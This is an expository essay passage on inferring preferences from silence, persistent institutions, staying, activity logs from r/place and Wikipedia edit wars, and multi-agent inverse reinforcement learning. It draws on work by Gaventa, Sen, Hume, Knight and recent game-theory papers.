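An arrangement that nobody challenges is harder to interpret than a voting rule, which at least leaves documents an observer can check. John Gaventa studied one such arrangement in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), about the Clear Fork Valley, in the mountains where Kentucky and Tennessee meet. A British-owned company had acquired most of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century. Residents were poor despite the valuable coal beneath them, and the company paid little local tax, yet for long periods residents hardly protested.

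Gaventa drew on the philosopher Steven Lukes, whose *Power: A Radical View* (1974) distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first and most visible is the power to win open disputes. The second is the power to keep a dispute from starting, for instance by keeping a subject off a council's agenda. The third is the power to shape what people want, or what they think is possible, so that they have no complaint to raise.

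Gaventa found all three in the valley. Miners who spoke up could lose their jobs and their company houses. Local politicians who depended on the coal interests had little reason to bring up the company's taxes. After several generations of defeat, he argued, many residents came to see their situation as natural, or at least beyond their power to change.

People may stay silent because they are content or because they have been defeated. To tell which, Gaventa looked at what residents did when the company's hold on them weakened. In the 1970s, new community groups and outside allies gave residents some protection, and residents began to challenge the company over land and taxes. If they had been content all along, a little protection should not have made much difference. But the new allies may also have changed residents' minds, and it is difficult to tell whether they uncovered existing grievances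 or taught new ones.

Another method is to compare similar places. Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both with filthy air. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation alone kept pollution off the agenda for years, with hardly any lobbying. Two cities are a small sample, and Crenson also blamed Gary's strong party organisation. Still, it would be odd if Gary took thirteen years longer because its residents minded smoke less.

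The anthropologist James Scott doubted that people who keep quiet have usually accepted their situation. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a Malaysian village of about seventy families. Irrigation had allowed two rice crops a year, and combine harvesters then took work that the poorer families depended on. The poor seldom confronted the landowners openly, but they pilfered rice, worked slowly, damaged machines, and criticised the rich among themselves. In Kuran's terms, they were falsifying their preferences. An observer can learn what people want in a village like Scott's by listening when the powerful are out of earshot, but in a place like Gaventa's valley, what people say in private may also reflect the power that others have over them.

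### Wanting only what one can get

Private opinions can change to fit circumstances even when nobody is trying to change them. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive. He named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's desire shrinks without his noticing, because it is unpleasant to want what he can't have. This differs from the way a Stoic or a Buddhist might deliberately train himself to be satisfied with less.

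Suppose someone asks the fox whether he wants grapes, and he sincerely says no. He is correctly reporting his present preference, but his answer is poor evidence that the fence around the vineyard does him no harm. Elster suggested that a desire is less suspect when the person could have acted otherwise. If the fox could reach the grapes and still left them alone, we would have better reason to believe he dislikes them.

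Amartya Sen applied a similar argument to health. He cited a survey done in a district near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so they were unlikely to be so much healthier than the men. Sen argued that they had learned to expect little and so did not see their condition as poor health.

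The figures can't show whether the widows felt well or thought they had no right to complain. Either way, a government that relied on their answers would have sent its doctors to the men. Sen later pointed to a similar pattern among Indian states. People in Kerala live longer than people in Bihar but report much more illness, perhaps because they have more schooling and more contact with doctors. In both cases Sen could compare what people said with other evidence, such as how long they lived. We have no such evidence for most preferences. We can't use death rates, for example, to find out whether a woman who says she likes staying at home would have liked a job.

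### Who may doubt what people say?

One objection is that these arguments allow outsiders to overrule anybody. Complaints would show that people are unhappy, and silence would show how thoroughly someone has shaped their minds, so no behaviour would count as acceptance. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what those people say and bully them in the name of the people's own freedom.

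Gaventa's method partly answers this objection because it could have produced evidence against his explanation. If the valley's residents had stayed quiet after they gained protection and allies, he would have had much less reason to think that power explained their silence. An analyst who can't name any evidence that would change her mind can't answer the objection this way.

An outsider who suspects that a widow's answer reflects low expectations does not have to choose for her. He can offer her a doctor, schooling or a safe place to live, and see what she does. This is roughly what Sen recommends, since he judges a society by what people are really able to do and be, and leaves them to decide which opportunities to take up. This approach works less well when a new option affects people who don't want it. For example, opening a mixed school may cause the girls' school that some families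 preferred to close.

The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to the picture of the deceived woman. She describes women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear veils outside the home. They told an interviewer that the veil was hot and awkward, but they also valued the standing it gave them and knew the consequences of leaving it off. They had made a bargain under constraint, and they could describe its terms. Dismissing their preferences as adaptive would ignore what they knew about their own lives. But because they chose under constraint, wearing the veil doesn't prove that they approved of it.

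A preference isn't wrong merely because circumstances produced it. Most people are fonder of their native language than of any other, and would have felt the same about another language if they had grown up with it. Elster's distinction between deliberate and unnoticed adjustment doesn't help much here, since few people chose to love their first language. The widows' case is troubling because they went without something they had strong reason to want, and their expectations made the loss harder to see.

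### The case for what has survived

Conservatives have a different reason to respect old arrangements, which does not depend on anyone's stated opinion. In his 1790 attack on the French Revolution, Edmund Burke argued that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the ages. The economist Friedrich Hayek later proposed how such wisdom could develop. Different groups follow different rules, and groups with useful rules prosper. Others join or imitate them, so useful rules can spread even when nobody can say what purpose they serve.

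In a 1929 story by G. K. Chesterton, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser man tells him to go away and think. Once the reformer can come back and say why somebody built the fence, the wiser man may let him destroy it.

Hayek's argument works only if many groups try different rules and bad results lead them to change. The clock change comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because Americans tried an alternative, disliked it and went back. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who leads the opposition to the new bill, relies on that history. But this was one small experiment during an energy crisis, and most institutions have not had even that. Even where the argument works, it supports keeping a rule without showing that people want it.

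In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued instead that most social institutions are by-products of conflicts over who gets what, and that they tend to favour whoever would lose less without an agreement.

A landowner and a tenant, for example, might divide a harvest of ten sacks by one of two customs. One gives the owner seven sacks and the tenant three, and the other gives each of them five. If they insist on different customs, nobody plants anything, and the owner lives on savings worth four sacks while the tenant has nothing.

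| | Tenant insists on 7–3 | Tenant insists on 5–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner insists on 7–3 | 7, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Owner insists on 5–5 | 4, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each custom is an equilibrium, but the owner's savings let him take bigger risks to get the one he prefers. He should insist on seven sacks if he thinks the tenant is more than 25 percent likely to give way. Without his savings, that threshold would be about 42 percent. The tenant should insist on equal shares only if she thinks the owner is more than 37.5 percent likely to agree. If the owner usually wins such contests, and later tenants expect him to, the unequal custom may last for centuries.

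The unequal custom is useful, as a follower of Hayek could point out, because both people eat better than they would without any custom. But the equal custom would have been just as useful, and its absence has nothing to do with wisdom. We can't tell from a custom's survival which account is right, because both predict it. They differ on what should make a custom change. On Knight's account, it should change when power does, so if tenants start a savings fund, equal shares should become more common even though farming stays the same. On Hayek's, it should change when people discover a rule that works better, even if nobody's power has changed.

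Each account is probably right about some arrangements. Driving on the right favours nobody in particular, so we can explain why it lasts without identifying winners. In Burkina Faso, families seem to have lost food by neglecting the women's plots, which is hard to explain if only useful arrangements survive. Chesterton's advice is also compatible with Knight's view. Anyone who asks why developers near Minneapolis wrote racial covenants into their deeds will soon find that the reason for the covenants is a reason to remove them.

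### Staying as consent

People who dislike an arrangement can sometimes leave it, so one might infer that those who stay have agreed to it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its authority.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that staying can imply consent only where a person "imagines that the matter depends on his choice". Most people think they owe allegiance to the country of their birth and have never supposed that they had a choice. Many could not leave anyway. Hume's example is a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume wrote that saying this man consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining there, even though he would drown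 if he left.

People always lose something by leaving, so staying shows only that a person doesn't expect to gain more than she would lose. If moving to another city would cost a tenant $8,000, she might stay because she loves her street, or she might stay even though she would pay $7,000 to live elsewhere. If moving would cost $200 and she still stays, she probably doesn't mind her street very much. The man on the ship would die if he left, so he might stay whatever he thinks of the captain.

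The observer also has to ask whether people know of somewhere better and whether it would admit them. And since leaving is harder for some people than for others, those who remain are not a representative sample of everyone who was once there. The economist Albert Hirschman noted in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality, who would also have complained the loudest, may be the first to leave a declining organisation. Complaints can then fall as the organisation gets worse. In Detroit, likewise, the views of those who stayed don't show what those who left thought.

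Hume also described a usurper who banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years with such discipline that nobody even murmurs against him. If the prince then returns with a foreign army and the people greet him with joy, their joy shows how reluctantly they had obeyed the usurper. An observer who visited in the usurper's eleventh year would have found a stable and peaceful country. Hume added that people do grow used to new rulers in time, and come to accept a family they once considered conquerors as lawful.

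Hume thought people owe allegiance even to governments they never consented to, because society could not survive without it. He believed almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation, so if only consent conferred authority, hardly any government would have it. He also warned against violent changes to established constitutions. He therefore agreed with Burke that people should be slow to overthrow an arrangement that has lasted, but he denied that it had lasted because they agreed to it.

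## What does the record of a contest show that its final state hides?

Hume's visitor, arriving in the usurper's eleventh year, would have seen a quiet country without learning how it became quiet. Most observers of a shared place have the same problem, because nobody records every fence, footpath and argument. Some online records are more complete. Reddit logged the changes to r/place, a picture that millions of people drew together, and Wikipedia stores past versions of its articles, so researchers can compare the result with what people were trying to do along the way.

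### Millions of people and one canvas

Reddit, a website of discussion forums, opened r/place on 1 April 2017. *Instruction vs. emergence on r/place* (Litherland and Mørch, 2021) describes the rules. The canvas was a white square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Anyone with a Reddit account could change any pixel to one of 16 colours, but then had to wait at least five minutes before changing another. Reddit set no goal and ended the event without warning after 72 hours.

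Reddit held the event again in 2022 and 2023, adding space and colours in steps. The 2017 figures below and all the automation figures come from *How Millions Coordinate at Scale* (Wu and Silva, 2024). The rest come from *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025).

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
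| Users who placed pixels | 1.2 million | 10.4 million | 8.6 million |
| Placements | 16.6 million | 160 million | 134 million |
| Pixels on the canvas at the end | 1 million | 4 million | 6 million |
| Placements by probable automated accounts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 17% |

The last row counts accounts that, on average, placed pixels more often than once every five minutes, so it misses any program that kept to the waiting time. The 2022 figure is also doubtful because Wu and Silva count 108 million participants that year, about ten times as many as Reddit did. If their data split one user into several, some automated accounts would look like ordinary people. But Falmagne and colleagues also estimate that under 1 percent of placements in 2022 broke the waiting rule, so the jump in 2023 is probably real.

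One person placing a pixel every five minutes couldn't draw much, so people formed groups. They drew national flags, team logos and video game characters, and then had to defend them, because anyone could paint over them.

### Who tried and failed

The 2017 canvas had room for a million pixels, and people placed more than 16 million, so at most 6 percent of their placements could still be there at the end. Volunteers later compiled an atlas of almost 1,500 objects on the canvas, but *Two Ways of Understanding Social Dynamics* (2022) notes that it covers only the final picture. It therefore leaves out people whose work was overwritten and did not survive to the end.

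Wu and Silva used the log to look for failed projects. They divided snapshots of the 2017 canvas into patches of similar colour and merged patches that seemed to be the work of the same people, judging by who tended to place matching pixels side by side. They then traced each group from one snapshot to the next. No independent list of failed projects exists, so they could measure the method's accuracy only on images that survived.

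Members of one group, r/BlueCorner, worked hard early on to turn a corner of the canvas blue, but later lost much of their territory. The people who drew the American flag kept it through constant overwriting. A first attempt at the *Mona Lisa* collapsed, but a later one succeeded. Someone who saw only the final canvas would underestimate how many people had wanted a blue corner, and would not know that an earlier attempt at the *Mona Lisa* had failed.

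Wu and Silva also tested whether a program could predict which groups would succeed from when they started, how many people and pixels they had, and how varied their colours were. They gave it a score from 0 to 1, based on the share of successes it found and the share of its predicted successes that were real. It scored 0.09 on snapshots from the first 48 hours and 0.67 on later ones, so even two-thirds of the way through the event, these facts were of very little use for predicting who would win. Alliances and planned attacks, which were not in the program's data, may have mattered more. The winners might also have been different if Reddit had ended the event a day earlier, even with the same participants and the same preferences.

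Researchers with a full log can still easily describe a contest from the winners' point of view. Wu and Silva call a placement "adversarial" if its colour differs from the final image's colour at that spot. If people spent two days on a picture that somebody else then replaced, under this definition they count as adversaries of the replacement before it existed. Falmagne and colleagues instead compare each placement with the colour that the pixel had held longest over the previous three hours. They count a change from that colour as an attack and a return to it as a defence.

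### The price of holding a position

Suppose two images each cover 367 pixels, the average size in 2022. Nobody attacks the first, so its makers need only 367 placements. A hundred people attack the second for ten hours, each changing a pixel every five minutes. They change 1,200 pixels an hour, so the defenders need another 12,000 placements to repair the damage. The two images look equally secure at the end, but the second group made more than 30 times as many placements.

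The log therefore contains some evidence, missing from the final canvas, of how strongly people care. This evidence covers only the second group, because nobody attacked the first, which might have fought just as hard.

Defending an image against a hundred attackers takes about a hundred defenders, because everyone has to wait equally long between placements. People who like the image but are doing something else don't help. In 2017, Wu and Silva found only a weak link between the size of a Reddit forum and how much its members did on the canvas. The large gaming forums were less active than groups formed just for the event and groups devoted to countries. So the space a subject occupied is a poor guide to how many people liked it.

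Organisation seems to have mattered too. Falmagne and colleagues trained a program to predict sudden takeovers, in which more than 35 percent of an image's pixels differed from their usual colours and this share was at least six times its recent average. The program identified half of the takeovers that were less than 20 minutes away, with a false alarm rate of 3.6 percent. Simple images, poorly coordinated activity and a history of attacks raised the predicted risk. Falmagne and colleagues admit that their explanations of these signals are partly conjecture, and many takeovers came without warning. They also count takeovers that defenders later reversed, so the makers of an image that looks untouched may have lost it and won it back.

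Automation weakens the link between effort and desire. Someone who leaves a script running overnight may make hundreds of placements and care less than a person who sets an alarm to make three.

### When only white was left

About 82 hours into the 2022 r/place event, Reddit removed every colour except white from the palette, and users gradually erased the canvas over the last 86 minutes. They had changed the top left pixel about 98,000 times, or once every three seconds, but it ended up the same white as a few thousand pixels that had never been any other colour.

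A program that inferred people's preferences from this last state, as RLSP infers Alice's from her room, would conclude that millions of people had worked for three and a half days because they wanted a blank square. People placed the white pixels voluntarily, but their only alternative was to place nothing. A white pixel therefore shows at most that somebody preferred adding it to leaving the canvas alone, perhaps to spite a rival or to join in the ending.

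The log gives the exact moment when the rule changed, so an analyst can use the canvas from just before it. That is better, but it still favours whoever was ahead at the time. She could instead record the colour each pixel held longest, which would give more credit to groups that lost late and less to groups that arrived late, but that wouldn't simply show what people wanted either.

In 2023, Reddit limited users to white, black and greys for about 47 minutes before allowing only white. Many of them were angry about new charges for outside apps, and they used the time to write an obscene message about the chief executive, Steve Huffman, in giant white letters. The final white canvas had no trace of the message. Reddit had also removed a drawing of Huffman under a guillotine. Moderators did not have to wait between placements, and the final canvas did not show whether the company had deleted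 an image or rivals had painted over it.

### Measuring a dispute on Wikipedia

Close to 99 percent of articles in the English Wikipedia develop peacefully, according to *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012). In the rest, editors fight edit wars, repeatedly undoing one another's changes. The number of edits doesn't reveal which articles these are. The article on pumpkins had about as many edits as some fiercely disputed ones, such as the article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim.

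Counting reverts, which restore an earlier version of an article, is better but still misleading. Many reverts only remove vandalism, and others are a normal part of negotiation. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) cites the popular advice that editors should make bold changes, revert the ones they can't accept, and then discuss them.

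Yasseri and colleagues therefore count only mutual reverts, where each of two editors has reverted the other. Their score for an article, which they had introduced in *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011), is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ).

For each pair of editors who have reverted each other, Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits the two have made to the article. The formula takes the smaller number from each pair and adds these up, leaving out the largest so that a feud between two people scores zero. E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts.

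Suppose Ida has made 400 edits to an article, Karl 250 and Leo 100, and all three have reverted one another. Each pair contributes the smaller of its two edit counts, which gives 250, 100 and 100. Without the largest, the sum is 200, and multiplying by the number of editors, three, gives a score of 600. A vandal with two edits who traded reverts with Ida would add only 2 to the sum. Vandals usually have few edits because administrators ban them early.

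Human readers mostly agreed that articles scoring above 1,000 were controversial. In January 2010, about 12,000 of 3.2 million articles scored that high, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

### Peace, truce and endless war

The score hardly ever falls, so its graph is flat during quiet periods. Yasseri and colleagues found three patterns. In some articles, the score rises steeply and then levels off, and they conclude that the editors have reached a consensus. In others, wars and truces alternate. In a sample of 44 articles about settled facts and concepts, a new war began about every 1,300 edits, perhaps because newcomers disliked what their predecessors had agreed. In a few, the fighting never stops.

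An article during a truce looks like one whose dispute has been settled for good. The edit history helps readers tell them apart, but only after enough time has passed.

Most of these wars involve few people. In many articles, five pairs of editors, at most ten people, accounted for more than half of the score for long periods. A dispute over an article may therefore show very little about how its readers are divided. In the endless wars, however, new editors replace those who leave, which suggests that the disagreement is widespread outside Wikipedia too.

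The word "consensus" needs caution here because Yasseri and colleagues infer it from a lack of mutual reverts, much as an outsider might have inferred contentment from the silence in Gaventa's valley. When the researchers read the articles' discussion pages, they found that debates "rarely conclude on the basis of merit". Most ended because someone from outside intervened, one group clearly outnumbered the other, or people were exhausted, and any of these would also flatten the graph.

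### What settles the wording

When a dispute wears people out, whoever can keep going longest has the advantage. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024), an account of Wikipedia by people who edit its mathematics articles, describes their own burnout, sometimes severe, and suggests moving to another subject area as one remedy. If Karl does that, Ida's wording stands, and the article doesn't show that he still thinks it is wrong.

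Policy also affects the outcome. Wikipedia's three-revert rule forbids an editor to revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours. If Ida and Leo agree, they have six reverts a day between them, while Karl has three, however strongly he feels. Like Reddit's five-minute wait, the rule stops one determined person from overwhelming everyone else, but it gives an advantage to people with allies. Wikipedia also requires reliable sources, and *Contested Citations* (2025) points out that citations can themselves be disputed. An editor may lose an argument because she can't find an acceptable source, even if most people agree with her.

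Administrators can ban editors or lock a page so that only experienced users can change it. If an article stays the same after a lock, we learn about the people who can still edit it, not those who lost access.

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) summarises research showing that articles tend to become more moderate in tone as people edit them. (NPOV means "neutral point of view", one of Wikipedia's main policies.) The paper gives three reasons: slanted articles attract opponents, the most biased contributors drop out, and others tone down what they write. A balanced article might therefore be the work of moderate people, a compromise between extreme ones, or what was left after the extreme ones gave up. An analyst can start to tell these apart by checking in the edit history whether the same people stayed and changed how they wrote.

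Grokipedia, a recent rival to Wikipedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produced with its language model Grok, gives some idea of how much an encyclopedia's text depends on who controls it. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared its entries with the matching Wikipedia articles on a scale where higher numbers mean greater similarity. The average was 0.73 for subjects on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics and 0.82 for the rest. So once Wikipedia's editors no longer had a say, the wording differed more, on average, on the subjects they had fought over most. These scores don't show which version is closer to what most people think, or whether Musk chose the individual differences.

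### What is missing from a complete log

A log records only the people who took part. Mediaweek's *Reddit reveals 2022 highlights in annual Reddit Recap* reports that people viewed the 2022 canvas more than 157 million times, but only 10.4 million users placed anything on it. We don't know whether those who only watched liked what they saw, didn't care, or thought one pixel would make no difference. The log also reveals little about who the participants were. *Latent Structure in Collaboration* (2018) notes that Reddit disguised the usernames in the 2017 data, so researchers could not link placements to profiles, and some people used several accounts.

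A log also doesn't record why people acted. Users often repainted a pixel in the colour it already had. Wu and Silva count these placements as wasted and treat them as a sign of poor coordination, but Falmagne and colleagues think people probably made them to get their usernames attached to the pixel. On Wikipedia, an editor who deletes a paragraph about a scandal may be trying to hide the scandal, or may be moving the paragraph to a longer, separate article. The deletion looks the same in both cases, and *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* advises researchers to read the discussion before they judge.

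People may also defend things they never wanted. Litherland and Mørch read the forums where r/place groups planned their images. When outsiders added an object to a group's picture, the group first tried to remove it. If they couldn't, they sometimes worked it into the design. From then on, the log would show them protecting an object they would rather not have had.

Some people act on somebody else's wishes. In 2022, popular streamers told their viewers what to draw and whose images to attack. One of them, xQc, peaked at 233,000 viewers. If one in a hundred had placed a pixel when he asked, they could have covered six average-sized images at once. An analyst who treated each of those placements as a separate vote would count one man's idea more than 2,000 times.

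Conflicts that never start are the hardest to detect. A small group might want the space under a large flag but leave it alone because thousands of people would repair it. The log of that flag would look just like the log of a flag that everyone liked. Similarly, U.S. Steel hardly needed to lobby in Gary. Any method that infers what several people want from the full history of their actions has to assume something about what they expected one another to do.

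Activity on the canvas peaked during the evening in the Americas, so an American flag presumably had fewer defenders while most Americans were asleep. If attacks on it increased during those hours, that would suggest some people had been waiting for a better chance. This evidence would not be conclusive, because people in Europe and Asia would have been awake then, and they may have wanted different things from people in the Americas all along.

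## What can multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning recover?

On r/place, people decided whether to attack a flag based partly on how many defenders they expected, and defenders decided whether to set an alarm based on how many attackers they expected. A method designed for one person can't account for these expectations because it treats other people as part of the environment. Researchers in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning try to infer the rewards of several people at once from how they act towards one another.

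Researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several players. A Markov game specifies the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability that each combination of actions leads from one state to another, and a separate reward function for each player, which may depend on what everybody does. If three flatmates have five possible actions each, they can combine them in 125 ways at every step, and any one of them may feel differently about each combination.

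When Alice lives alone, an observer looks for a reward function under which her behaviour is best or nearly best. In a Markov game, the best behaviour for each player depends on what the others do. The observer therefore looks for a list of reward functions, one for each player, under which the players' behaviour is in equilibrium. The feasible reward set contains every such list.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) traces the field to 2010 work by Natarajan and colleagues, who assumed that a central controller directed all the agents, so no agent had to predict what the others would do. In 2011 Waugh and colleagues inferred payoffs from correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate on a shared signal such as a traffic light. Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed in 2015 that a computer can quickly find payoffs that explain such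 behaviour if it knows the structure of the game. If it doesn't, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Yu and colleagues handled larger problems in 2019 by assuming that players make mistakes, but their method returns one reward function per player and doesn't show which others would fit equally well.

### One equilibrium, many games

Freihaut and Ramponi use a version of the stag hunt, the game that Jon and Noor played with their video app, to show how little one equilibrium reveals. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare, and in this version it takes both of them to catch either animal. A stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare 1. If they choose different animals, they both get nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria.

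Suppose an observer sees them hunt stag every day. If this is an equilibrium, neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone:

R₁(stag, stag) ≥ R₁(hare, stag)

R₂(stag, stag) ≥ R₂(stag, hare).

Here R₁ and R₂ are the hunters' rewards, and each bracket gives hunter 1's choice and then hunter 2's. The observer has only these two inequalities from which to infer eight payoffs. Four of the payoffs appear in neither inequality, including both hunters' payoffs when they both hunt hare, so the observer can give those four any values. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit the inequalities. The table shows them beside the real one, with hunter 1's payoff first.

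| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | Real game | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In game X, each hunter prefers stag whatever the other does. An observer who believed this was the real game would expect them to keep hunting stag even if they stopped trusting each other, but in the real game they might well switch to hare. In game Y, either hunter can switch to hare without losing any points himself, and the other then loses 3 points. A robot that took hunter 1's place and relied on game Y might hunt hare, expecting to lose nothing, but in the real game both it and hunter 2 would get nothing.

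An even simpler explanation is that the hunters don't care about anything. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that if every outcome is worth zero to everyone, nobody can gain by changing what they do, so any behaviour is an equilibrium.

One-person inverse reinforcement learning has the same defect, but a single person's optimal plans are all worth the same to her, while the hunters' two equilibria are worth 3 and 1. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards under which every equilibrium of the real game remains an equilibrium, which would exclude games X and Y. But the observer would then need to know about equilibria that the hunters aren't playing, and computing even one equilibrium of a general Markov game can be infeasible.

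Rare actions cause a different problem. If hunter 1 always hunts stag, stag must be at least as good for him as hare. If he deliberately hunts hare one day in a million, the two must be equally good for him, because in an exact equilibrium nobody ever takes an action that is worse for them than another. An observer could watch for years without being able to tell these cases apart, yet they allow very different payoffs. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that, for this reason, no fixed amount of data is enough to estimate the feasible set in every game.

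The task becomes possible if the observer knows that players take each action either never or at least, say, 1 percent of the time. She then needs about 300 observations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular action that rare. Barbara and colleagues show that halving her error also takes about four times as much data. Assuming that players may be slightly wrong about what is best has a similar effect. Both assumptions let the observer find out what the feasible set contains, but neither makes the set small.

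### Learning from mistakes

People who occasionally make mistakes reveal more than people who never do. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player is Boltzmann-rational, as RLSP assumes Alice to be, and correctly expects the others to be so too. If hunter 1 hunts stag with probability p₁ and hunter 2 with probability p₂, then

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = k₁ × [p₂x − (1 − p₂)y].

Here x is how much better stag is than hare when the other hunter goes for stag, and y is how much better hare is than stag when the other goes for hare. In the real game x is 3 and y is 1. The number k₁ is hunter 1's precision. When it is zero he chooses between the two with equal probability, and when it is high he almost never takes the worse option.

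Freihaut and Ramponi suppose that hunter 1 has a precision of 0.5 and hunts stag 78 percent of the time, while hunter 2 has a precision of 1 and hunts stag 89 percent of the time. The two hunters' equations become

0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58

0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14,

and the solution is x = 3 and y = 1, apart from rounding. This excludes game X, where y is −1, and game Y, where x is 0.

To get this far, the observer had to know both hunters' precisions and that the hunters had the same payoffs. Without that symmetry, each hunter has his own x and y, and his behaviour gives only one equation for the two unknowns. Hunter 1's behaviour would fit x = 3 and y = 1, but also x = 2.9 and y = 0. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, noisy behaviour reveals how good each action is on average, given what the other players usually do, but not how good it is against each action they might take. Even with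 symmetry, the observer can recover only differences between payoffs. She learns that stag beats hare by 3 when the other hunter cooperates, but not what either is worth.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the precision together with the payoffs, instead of assuming that the observer already knows it. But it has to fix the overall size of the payoffs in advance, because doubling every payoff and halving the precision would leave the players' behaviour unchanged.

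Freihaut and Ramponi also say that noise leaves only one equilibrium, so there is no need to ask which one people reached. That is true of the noisy hunters above, but not in general. If both hunters have a precision of 5, the same equation has three solutions in which they behave alike, hunting stag about 0.8 percent of the time, 17 percent of the time, or almost always. Someone who has seen how often each hunts stag can still use the equation, but someone who knows only their payoffs can't tell which of the three to expect.

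### Assuming a simpler game

Another remedy is to assume more about the game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so both players' behaviour is evidence about the same set of payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, count the equations that this behaviour supplies when players are noisy. If one player has m actions and the other has n, there are m + n − 2 equations. With five actions each, that is 8 equations for 25 unknown payoffs.

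Liao and colleagues therefore also assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d features the observer already knows, much as RLSP does with Alice's room. The weights are then unique if and only if d of the equations are independent, so the five-action game can have at most eight features if the weights are to be unique. When they aren't unique, the method estimates the set of weights that remain possible.

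A zero-sum game is a poor model of a shared flat because the occupants' interests can overlap. Mira and Tom disagree about the temperature, but both lose if the pipes freeze. An observer who assumed that their interests were opposed would wrongly infer, from Mira's wish to keep the pipes working, that Tom wanted them to burst.

### Changing the conditions

Observers can make weaker assumptions if they see the same people in different conditions. Suppose someone offers hunter 1 a bonus for hunting hare, and he keeps hunting stag until the bonus reaches 3. The observer then knows how much more he valued hunting stag than hunting hare, without assuming anything about noise or hunter 2's tastes.

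*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett, 2016) develops a general method of this kind. An analyst observes slightly different versions of one game, such as two firms competing in several cities, or drivers choosing routes as tolls and roadworks change. She knows the tolls, and knows that any other differences are small. The method finds every game consistent with all the observations and measures how far apart those games are, so she can see how much she has learned. It assumes nothing about how people settle on one equilibrium when several are possible, but it requires her to know how often each combination of actions occurred in each version.

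People also change one another's conditions by being different company. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, person i in a group of n acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the others' r).

The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the person wants for herself, and λᵢ measures her altruism. At λᵢ = 0 she ignores other people, at 1 she counts their average welfare as much as her own, and at −1 she is as keen to harm them as to benefit herself.

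Suppose Mira lives with Tom, to whom an hour of heating is worth 2 points, and acts as though it were worth 3 to her. She may like heating that much and ignore Tom. Or it may be worth only 1 to her, and she may care about his comfort as much as her own. Now suppose she moves in with Lena, who dislikes heating and values it at −1, and Mira acts as though it were worth nothing. The two flats give

r + 2λ = 3

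r − λ = 0,

so r and λ are both 1. Mira likes heating a little and cares about her flatmates a lot.

This calculation took Tom's and Lena's tastes as known, but Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can work out everyone's tastes together. Suppose there is one more person than the game has places, and the observer sees each person in two different groups. If the players are in quantal response equilibrium, she can recover everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. For three people who live together in pairs, seeing all three pairs is enough. If she sees only one group, she can't fully recover the intrinsic rewards, even if she already knows how altruistic everyone is.

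The two groups must also differ enough in how the surroundings respond to what a person does. If Tom and Lena both left the thermostat alone and otherwise behaved alike, watching Mira live with the second of them would teach the observer nothing new about her. Her flatmates must also care about something, because she can't show concern for someone who is indifferent to everything.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two methods on simulated players. The direct method computes the equilibrium that each candidate reward would produce and compares it with what the players did. The policy-first method estimates how each player behaves, then searches for rewards that make every player's behaviour close to a noisy best reply. The policy-first method is faster because it doesn't compute equilibria.

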